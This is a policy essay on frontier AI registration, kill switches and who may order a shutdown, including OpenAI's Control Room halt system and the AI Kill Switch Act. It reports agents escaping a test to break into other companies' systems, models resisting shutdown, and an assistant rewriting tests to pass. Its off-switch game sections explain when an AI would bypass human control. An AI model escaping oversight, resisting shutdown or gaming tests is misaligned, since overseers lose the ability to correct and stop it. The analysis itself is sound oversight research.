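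Open-weight models create a similar gap. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not count as a frontier developer in California, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations. It could still remove the model's safeguards or train it in a dangerous specialty.

Inference does not count towards these thresholds unless it forms part of training. If each of the 5,000 copies runs on eight of the chips described earlier, the company uses 40,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. The research programme would then use as much compute every ten weeks as it takes to make a frontier model, without triggering any new duty.

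The revenue test has a different weakness. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing is not a large developer in either state, unless it has affiliates with large revenues. It would not have to register in New York or send California its summaries of internal risk. Such a laboratory is also the most likely not to release its best model.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and should favour ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. But it can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the enacted version, the legislature has to pass a new law for each change, and one legislative session can take longer than the eight months in which the compute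 requirement halves.

Several thresholds would be harder to avoid than one. McKernon and colleagues suggest registering a model that meets any of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ training operations;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, a token being a word or part of a word;
- at least 10¹² parameters active while it runs (the parameters are mostly its weights);
- at least 10²³ training operations, if the model specialises in or lowers the barrier to a high-risk field such as biological weapons, cyberattack or self-improvement.

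The last condition would cover the distilled research model if the duty to register applied before release. The same design lets a developer register related models as a family and file in full again only when a new version exceeds the old by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. New agent software of the kind that sharply raised Astra's score changes none of the first three, so a new filing would depend on measuring dangerous abilities, for which the authors admit reliable tests do not yet exist.

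A register can also have a lower threshold than a licence, because the developer of a harmless model only has to spend some time filling in a form. Governments could reasonably require a short entry at 10²⁵ operations and a full entry at 10²⁶, and add a separate duty for any model that a company runs internally on more than a set amount of compute.

### Trade secrets, security and large companies

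Companies worry that a register would expose their methods. Both states have done much to address this concern. California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records law, and restricts the summaries to officials who need to see them. New York also exempts incident reports. Since these protections also keep outsiders from checking the officials' work, it would be better to collect fewer secrets. An official deciding whether to stop a model needs to know what it can do, what it has permission to do and who can access it, much more than the details of its training algorithm.

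Confidential records can still leak. In 2014 hackers copied background records on about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, which did not discover the theft until 2015. A register of frontier models would also attract thieves, and every state that built its own would add another target. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. That would save money, but the shared platform would need stronger protection than any single state's register. The most sensitive details, such as the layout of a site, could stay with the company for inspectors to read there.

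Registration is cheap enough that it would do little by itself to protect large companies from smaller competitors. Checks by customers are more of a problem, because McKernon and colleagues expect developers to assure their business clients that a model is either registered or demonstrably exempt. A small company might struggle to prove that its model is exempt, so a cautious bank might buy from Anthropic or OpenAI instead. The authority could prevent this by issuing free exemption certificates.

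Opponents also fear that a register would lead to stricter regulation. McKernon and colleagues deny that theirs is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they expect it to make licensing, restricted access and compulsory off switches possible. Hadfield expects registration to evolve into licensing. Critics of regulatory capture may add that by 2023 Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI for five years. Opponents are right that an office able to refuse or cancel a registration already has much of the power of a licensing authority. The law should therefore list the grounds for removal and let the company contest it. New York's office has to give notice and hold a hearing before it can impose a fine of $1,000 a day, and a company that could lose all its customers if removed should get at least as much protection.

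## What it takes to shut down an advanced AI system

A model can keep running after it is removed from a register, so stopping it is a separate engineering task. The difficulty depends on which part of the system the authority wants to stop and how many copies of the model exist.

### What a kill switch might stop

An AI service has several parts that someone could switch off, and different people control them. The times below are rough estimates, except for OpenAI's published figure for inference.

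| What stops | Who controls it | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's access | The developer, or the cloud company that sells access | Seconds to minutes | The model, for everyone else |
| An agent's tools | Whoever runs the agent's software | Seconds to minutes | The model, and any program the agent has already started |
| Inference | Whoever operates the servers | 35 seconds in OpenAI's research systems | The weights, ready to restart |
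| A training run | The developer | Minutes | Saved copies of the half-trained model |
| A data centre | Its owner or electricity supplier | Minutes to hours | Copies at other sites |
| Chips | Their owner, or the maker if it built in a remote lock | Minutes with a lock, days without | The weights, which can run on other chips |
| Every copy of the weights | Nobody, once a copy has leaked | Possibly never | The knowledge of how to train the model again |

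What to shut down depends on where the danger comes from. If a customer is using a chatbot to plan a fraud, the developer can close that account without affecting anyone else. Closing accounts would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, because the research model behind most of it had no customers. OpenAI had to act on the agents' tools and on inference. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools that could reach the internet.

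Taking away an agent's tools does not undo what it has already done with them. A password it copied still works until somebody changes it, and a program it started on another machine keeps running until somebody finds it.

Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so a training run is easy to stop and resume, but a halted run can leave behind a model that already works. Developers themselves currently make most decisions about when to stop or resume. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Some of Astra's training continued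 under the strictest controls while other work stayed paused, and the company released the model in September. OpenAI itself judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were good enough to continue.

Cutting the power to a data centre also stops the work of everyone else who rents machines there, and the model can restart at another site. Cutting the power makes sense as a last resort, when the operator refuses an order or has lost control of its software.

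### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the main figure, which is that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in research jobs. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job.
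2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses and the model produces nothing more.

The delay happens because the servers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

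The servers refuse the request, so a halt works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs until it works again, so an agent could not keep itself running by crashing Control Room.

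The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring model decides to stop the job, and that decision can take hours. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet, and OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job until about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts was already in place. The company has since described a stricter rule, under which the system automatically stops a job once monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

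Suppose 5,000 copies of the hypothetical research model from earlier sections are designing its successor. If each copy takes one action every five seconds, together they take 1,000 actions a second, or 35,000 more actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours. Faster decisions would therefore prevent far more harm than a faster switch, but they also require constant monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. For 5,000 copies on 40,000 chips, that equals another 8,000 chips.

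The figure also covers only part of what OpenAI runs. Control Room governs all of the company's frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The company's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedure for taking models down. Control Room works by refusing inference, so it would stop reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. It would not stop the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text without generating any, so that stage would need a different shutdown method.

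It is less clear whether the 35-second figure applies when OpenAI's employees use an unreleased model in their ordinary work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage from research. 日本時事新聞 reports that models at this stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and that OpenAI relies less on isolating them and more on their alignment and on monitoring. A public authority would most want a tested way to shut models down during this kind of use.

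Even if every copy of the hypothetical model were stopped, its work would remain. Its successor might already be in training, using code that the copies wrote. An order that named only the first model would not stop that training run, so an authority would have to decide whether to stop the successor too and have people check the code before anyone used it again.

### Copies outside the developer's control

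Companies design online services to survive failures. If one site goes down, software sends customers' requests to another, so shutting down one site does not necessarily stop the service. Different companies may also host copies of the same system. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as cloud providers. A complete shutdown may therefore require several companies to act, and the more companies are involved, the greater the chance of a delay. If ten hosts each have a 95% chance of carrying out an order on time, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten will do so is only about 60%.

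A developer could reduce this problem by making every server, including those of its partners, renew a short-lived permission before running the model. To stop the model everywhere, the developer would stop issuing permissions. This is roughly how Control Room works inside OpenAI. However, every customer would then depend on a single system, whose failure could take down the service worldwide.

Anyone who stole a model would remove the permission check, and anyone running an open-weight model could do the same. An authority can then act only against the people and machines running the copy.

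Deleting the weights is not always desirable, even when the developer holds every copy. Investigators may need the model to reproduce what went wrong, and the developer may be able to make it safe. Encrypting the weights is a useful compromise, and OpenAI chose it for the research model after the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can run an encrypted copy without the key, but the developer can restore it later. To delete the model permanently, the developer can destroy the key, which is much quicker than finding every backup but works only if no unencrypted copy exists.

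In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith explains that businesses using AI can no longer simply switch it off, because the model does not run on their premises. They may not even know when a supplier has added AI to software they already use. Some now ask for contracts that let them stop it. Bhargava thinks the main burden has to fall on developers, who can build a shutdown function into the model for other companies' systems to rely on. Much existing technology lacks this function, and adding it is expensive.

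### Hospitals and power grids

A shutdown is much more harmful when people rely on the model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a frontier model to read 2,000 test results a day and pass the urgent ones to doctors. Without the model, staff can read only 500 a day, so the backlog grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 4,500 after three days. If 2% of results are urgent, that backlog includes 90 urgent ones. An authority deciding whether to stop the model would have to weigh this harm against the danger the model poses. It would want to know in advance which customers have no other way of doing the work.

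A grid operator that uses the model to forecast electricity demand may be in a better position, because it can return to its old forecasting software, but only if it has kept the software up to date and some staff still know how to use it. Dependence on the model tends to grow, because an organisation saves money by giving up the alternative it would need in a shutdown.

A default that suits a research laboratory can be wrong for a hospital. If Control Room breaks down, researchers lose some time. If a hospital's model stopped whenever a similar system failed, a software fault could delay patients' care, and an attacker could cause the same harm by disabling that system. Essential services need a fallback that does not depend on the same system. Without one, an official who receives a serious warning will be tempted to wait for more evidence while the danger grows.

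### Partial measures and drills

Measures short of a full shutdown can reduce the danger while essential work continues. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend and shut down a system.

Throttling limits how much a model can do in a given time. If the company cut the 5,000 research copies to 1% of their normal speed, they would do about as much work as 50 copies at full speed, and staff would have more time to check it. Throttling helps against harm that grows with the number of actions, such as automated attacks on thousands of computers, but does little against harm that takes a single answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous pathogen.

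Disabling a capability is more precise. A developer can take away an agent's internet access, stop it from running code, or filter out its answers on a dangerous subject. The hospitals' model could still read test results without any of these abilities. This works only if the developer has correctly identified the dangerous ability and the model cannot get around the block.

Falling back to an older model preserves more of the service than a full shutdown would. The older model has a longer track record, and it may be safer if the newer model is dangerous because of its greater abilities. But it may share the newer model's faults if the developer trained both in similar ways. The company also needs enough chips ready to run the older model. If the company can serve only a tenth of normal demand, it should have decided beforehand to put hospitals and power companies first.

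OpenAI has used several of these measures on its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw while using a model built for long tasks, and that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. After the Hugging Face incident, it went through its research jobs one by one, restarting some under new controls and changing others before restarting them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. These examples show that a developer can stop and restart parts of its research, but they are little evidence of whether it could do the same with a service that hospitals rely on.

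Miotti's proposal to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes would test whether the main switch works, but a company could pass by preparing for that one event. A more demanding drill would be timed from the first warning, and staff would not know the date in advance. One cloud partner might fail to answer, and hospitals would have to switch to an older model. The company would then have to show that it could restart safely. Drills could begin with internal models or a single region to limit the risk to the public. A register could record how long each stage took, which would be more useful to an authority than the date of the last drill.

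### The off-switch game

A sufficiently capable AI might also resist being shut down, even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the AI is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the AI aims to do whatever is best for a human, but it is considering an action whose value to that human it does not know. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

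Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the AI switches itself off, the outcome is worth 0. If it waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The AI does better by letting the human decide, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good, because it is wrong in one case in five.

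Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. The human then allows the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. With a less reliable human, the AI would do better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

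The result also depends on how confident the AI is:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

An AI that learned more about what people want would usually become more confident, and so would have less reason to defer to a fallible human. This would be harmless if its confidence were justified, but an overconfident AI would also defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an AI less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible.

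A fixed error rate is a simplification, since in the paper's own model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the human wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one, which has higher stakes, only 12% of the time, waiting is worth about 5.4, still more than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality. A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion to the original, that if the human is imperfectly rational, the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

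### Objections to the game

The game assumes that nothing is lost by asking the human. If asking lowers the value of deferring by 1, for example because of a delay, that value becomes 7 − 12*e*, and the human must err less than a quarter of the time for deferring to be worthwhile. If asking lowers it by 4, the AI has no reason to wait even for a human who never errs. This is a difficulty for public oversight, since an official will usually take longer to decide than an engineer.

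The human's decision is also the AI's only source of new information in the game, a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time, but the AI could investigate for itself and err only 5% of the time. Deferring to the human is worth 5.6, while disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding is worth 7.4. An AI that was good at research would often have this option.

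Programmers can also give the AI a mistaken model of people. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, if the programmers wrongly led the AI to expect human error 40% of the time, it would value deferring at 3.2 and bypass the switch. If the human really errs only 5% of the time, deferring would have been worth 7.4. This objection is damaging because the switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake.

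Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the case for an AI deferring to a human relies on the AI valuing what it can learn from the human, and some AI agents might not. Even an AI that valued learning might not be certain it would learn what people actually prefer.

The original model also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI can do better by sometimes bypassing the switch even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an AI has a program that would delete some files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

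| | Program suits the old system | Program suits the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks first. A person with the old system expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and refuses, while a person with the new one expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and agrees. The average over all four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs the older kind of program without asking and asks only about the newer kind. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

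Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or letting the human and the AI communicate a little, can make the AI defer to the human less often. If the human knows everything the AI knows, however, the AI can always defer without any loss. The finding matters for a model that does most of a company's research, because the model will often know things its overseers do not, and a regulator will usually know less than the company's staff.

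In the game, the human presses the switch for their own benefit, and the AI is trying to serve that same human. A public order is more complicated because an official may order a shutdown to protect strangers, against the wishes of the customer the AI is serving. An AI that treated only its customer's choices as evidence of what is good would have no reason to accept the order.

Some researchers approach the problem without relying on uncertainty. *The Shutdown Problem* sets out the task of designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more, which is worrying for models built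 to work on long projects.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a more hopeful argument. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it, training a model to defer and penalising it for avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference stable. This approach may be closer to how companies build AI today, since they do not program models with explicit probabilities about what a human wants. But it depends on the training working as intended in situations the developer did not foresee.

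In recent tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, sometimes despite instructions to allow it, while others have complied. Researchers disagree about whether the interference reflects self-preservation or training that rewards models for finishing their tasks.

Under either explanation, the developer needs a halt that does not require the model's cooperation. In Control Room's design, the servers block the model from running, whatever it has been trying to do. But a model with permission to change the servers' software could defeat the halt. A company should therefore put the halt system on machines that a research model cannot alter before giving that model control over its own infrastructure.

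## Who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds

A developer can stop its own model whenever it chooses. The difficult case is when a public official wants a model shut down and its developer wants to keep it running. In June 2026 the US government won such a dispute within hours by using an export control law. Bills to create a power specifically for shutdowns followed, but in October Frazier and Lisa Klaassen still found it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

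### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

A shutdown mandate became a serious prospect in the United States when California's legislature passed *SB 1047* in August 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version that the developer controlled. The duty didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write down when it would shut a model down, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's machines.

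The bill required a shutdown capability but gave no official the power to order a shutdown. If a company refused to stop a dangerous model, California's attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, calling it too stringent, according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. He also warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to most of the later bills. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, includes no shutdown requirement.

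By September 2026 Newsom had come to support the idea. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill after a series of incidents with rogue AI. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom asked state officials for recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent verifier continually checking that it works.

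### How Washington switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter in which the US Department of Commerce told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models, for all foreign nationals. This applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

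The department let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that no government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, and that Anthropic chose to work with the department instead of going to court.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 usable as a cyberweapon. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that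 the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The legal basis was also in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it restricted access by foreign nationals of every country. It also did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

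The larger question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and receives an answer. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights, and the department has long classed cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. The department could argue that giving access amounts to releasing the technology, because a rival could use the answers to distil the model. Harvard Law Review finds this argument strained. The rules do not count handing over the version of a program that machines run as a release, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

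Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government's case. The rules define technology to include information needed to build or use a controlled item, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was in dispute.

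Critics called the order a false alarm. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and said the testers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt network defenders and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The public evidence does not settle whether the alarm was false. The government's decision to lift the controls after 18 days would make sense whether Anthropic had fixed a real danger or officials had exaggerated it.

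The process was poor either way. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that ten days before the letter of 12 June, the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The White House then used what the article calls the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the government had no standard way to evaluate such a risk and no proportionate remedy for it. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, provided the law guarded against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the letter came with no such protection.

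### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They complain in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Their bill would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

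The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If the chips in the earlier examples rent for $2 an hour, the Act would cover the hypothetical research model, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 208 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $417 million. It would not cover a distilled version that took 10²⁴ operations, at a cost of about $1.4 million, unless officials also counted the computing behind the original model.

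The Act covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This is narrower than the revenue tests in New York and California, which count everything a developer earns. Under a literal reading, a model that went on sale in January 2027 and earned $10 billion by December would not count until January 2028, by which time its developer would probably have replaced it. The Secretary could close this gap, because the Act calls for the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

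Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. SB 1047 expressly included training in a shutdown, but the Act's list does not mention training, so a company could argue that an order to shut down a system does not cover a successor still in training.

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

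- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

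Only the ground for deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. Loss of control, for example, could include a coding assistant that quietly rewrites a customer's test to make its own program pass, because the assistant is pursuing an unintended goal. The main restraint is that the action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their agreement. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and its logs, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work, and reports to Congress.

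A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no time limit on an order and does not specify what a company must show before it may restart the model.

### Whether the Act would reach the hard cases

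The sponsors wrote that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable and Mythos shutdown and the Hugging Face break-in, but the Secretary probably could not have used it in either case.

A tester jailbroke Fable 5 as a demonstration. Nobody died, the model did not escape anyone's control, and the worry was what customers might do with it. The bill allows an order only if there has been a covered incident. Some of the bill's supporters seem to expect a broader power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, such a risk can trigger the company's own graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, but it does not entitle the Secretary to issue an order.

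The Hugging Face agents come closer, because they pursued goals that OpenAI had not intended, which is a loss of control under the Act. However, the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test. The department could answer that the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that the Act does not require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment.

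A second difficulty is that neither of the models involved qualified if the revenue has to come from the model in question. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Sol had presumably generated no revenue in 2025, since it was newer than GPT-5.5, which was still OpenAI's flagship in mid-June. The unreleased model had generated no revenue at all.

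The Act can also be read more widely, as covering any model OpenAI runs whose computing costs enough, even one it never sells. Covered technology is defined only by the cost of its computing. Release and revenue appear only in the definition of a covered company, which OpenAI clearly became through its other products. The wider reading suits the bill's purpose, but Broadband Breakfast takes the narrower one, and a company facing a shutdown would certainly argue for the narrower one too. Legislators could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

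Even on the wider reading, an order would have added little in July, because the attack was over before OpenAI publicly took responsibility for it.

The hypothetical research model, whose 5,000 copies are designing their successor, is a better test because its work is continuing. If its developer sells nothing, the Act does not apply. If the developer has a successful product, the Act applies on the wider reading, and the testing exclusion should not matter because designing a successor is ordinary use. But the Secretary still needs an incident. If the company's tests showed that the model could break into most corporate networks and that staff no longer understood the code it writes, the Secretary could do nothing. If staff then found that some copies had been hiding actions from the monitoring system, the Secretary could order a shutdown the same day, although no one had been harmed.

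The department would first have to hear about the incident, and a company has 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. In that time the 5,000 copies, together taking 1,000 actions a second, would take about 1.3 billion more actions if the company let them continue. California's November report recommends cutting the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would reduce the figure to about 170 million.

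The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose. Developers learn how a model might resist shutdown by giving it the chance to do so in a controlled setting, and they would do this less often if every alarming result could lead to an order to shut down their main product. The supporters' case for the bill also depends on such tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute backed it partly because advanced models had tried to disable their oversight "in controlled testing". A better exclusion would apply only until a model affects a system or person outside the test environment.

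### Fines and the Act's prospects

A company that broke the Act's ordinary duties, for example by failing to maintain a working shutdown capability, could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. Breaking the emergency provisions, for example by defying an order, could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. These maximums are the same for every company, so they would burden a small company more than a large one.

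| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Top fine for defying an order, as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | About 15 times |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | About 1.5 times |
| $50 billion | $137 million | About 15% |

A company with revenue of $50 billion could pay the fine and still profit from running the banned model, if the model brought in most of that revenue and running it cost less than 85% of what it earned. The department would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing the fine. The more serious threat is that the department can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a district court for its own order. If the company ignores that order, its executives can be jailed for contempt of court.

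Under the bill, a minor breach or technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is fair for a late report, but a fault in the shutdown mechanism might look like a mere technical defect until someone needs to shut the system down.

At the end of November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats, who elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, will control the chamber. In September the Senate blocked a simpler Republican bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a means for people to shut their systems down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said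 about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

The bill's supporters cite polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters backed requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. The poll is evidence that voters support the capability, but weaker evidence of whether they would trust this or any other Secretary to decide when to use it.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC News that models cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should instead make companies monitor their models. He has a point about putting monitoring first, since OpenAI missed its agents' behaviour for weeks. But his argument is only about whether developers can stop their models, so it does not address the dispute over Fable 5, which was about the developer's willingness to do so.

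### Shutdown powers in California, Britain and the European Union

California's November report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Requiring a refusal protects companies that cooperate and makes political misuse harder, because officials must first ask the company to act. It also delays the shutdown, though a statute could limit the delay by treating silence for an hour or two as a refusal.

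The report would also go further than the federal bill. The Governor of California lists a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. That cap would cover the hypothetical research model without anyone having to prove an incident. None of this is law, but California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

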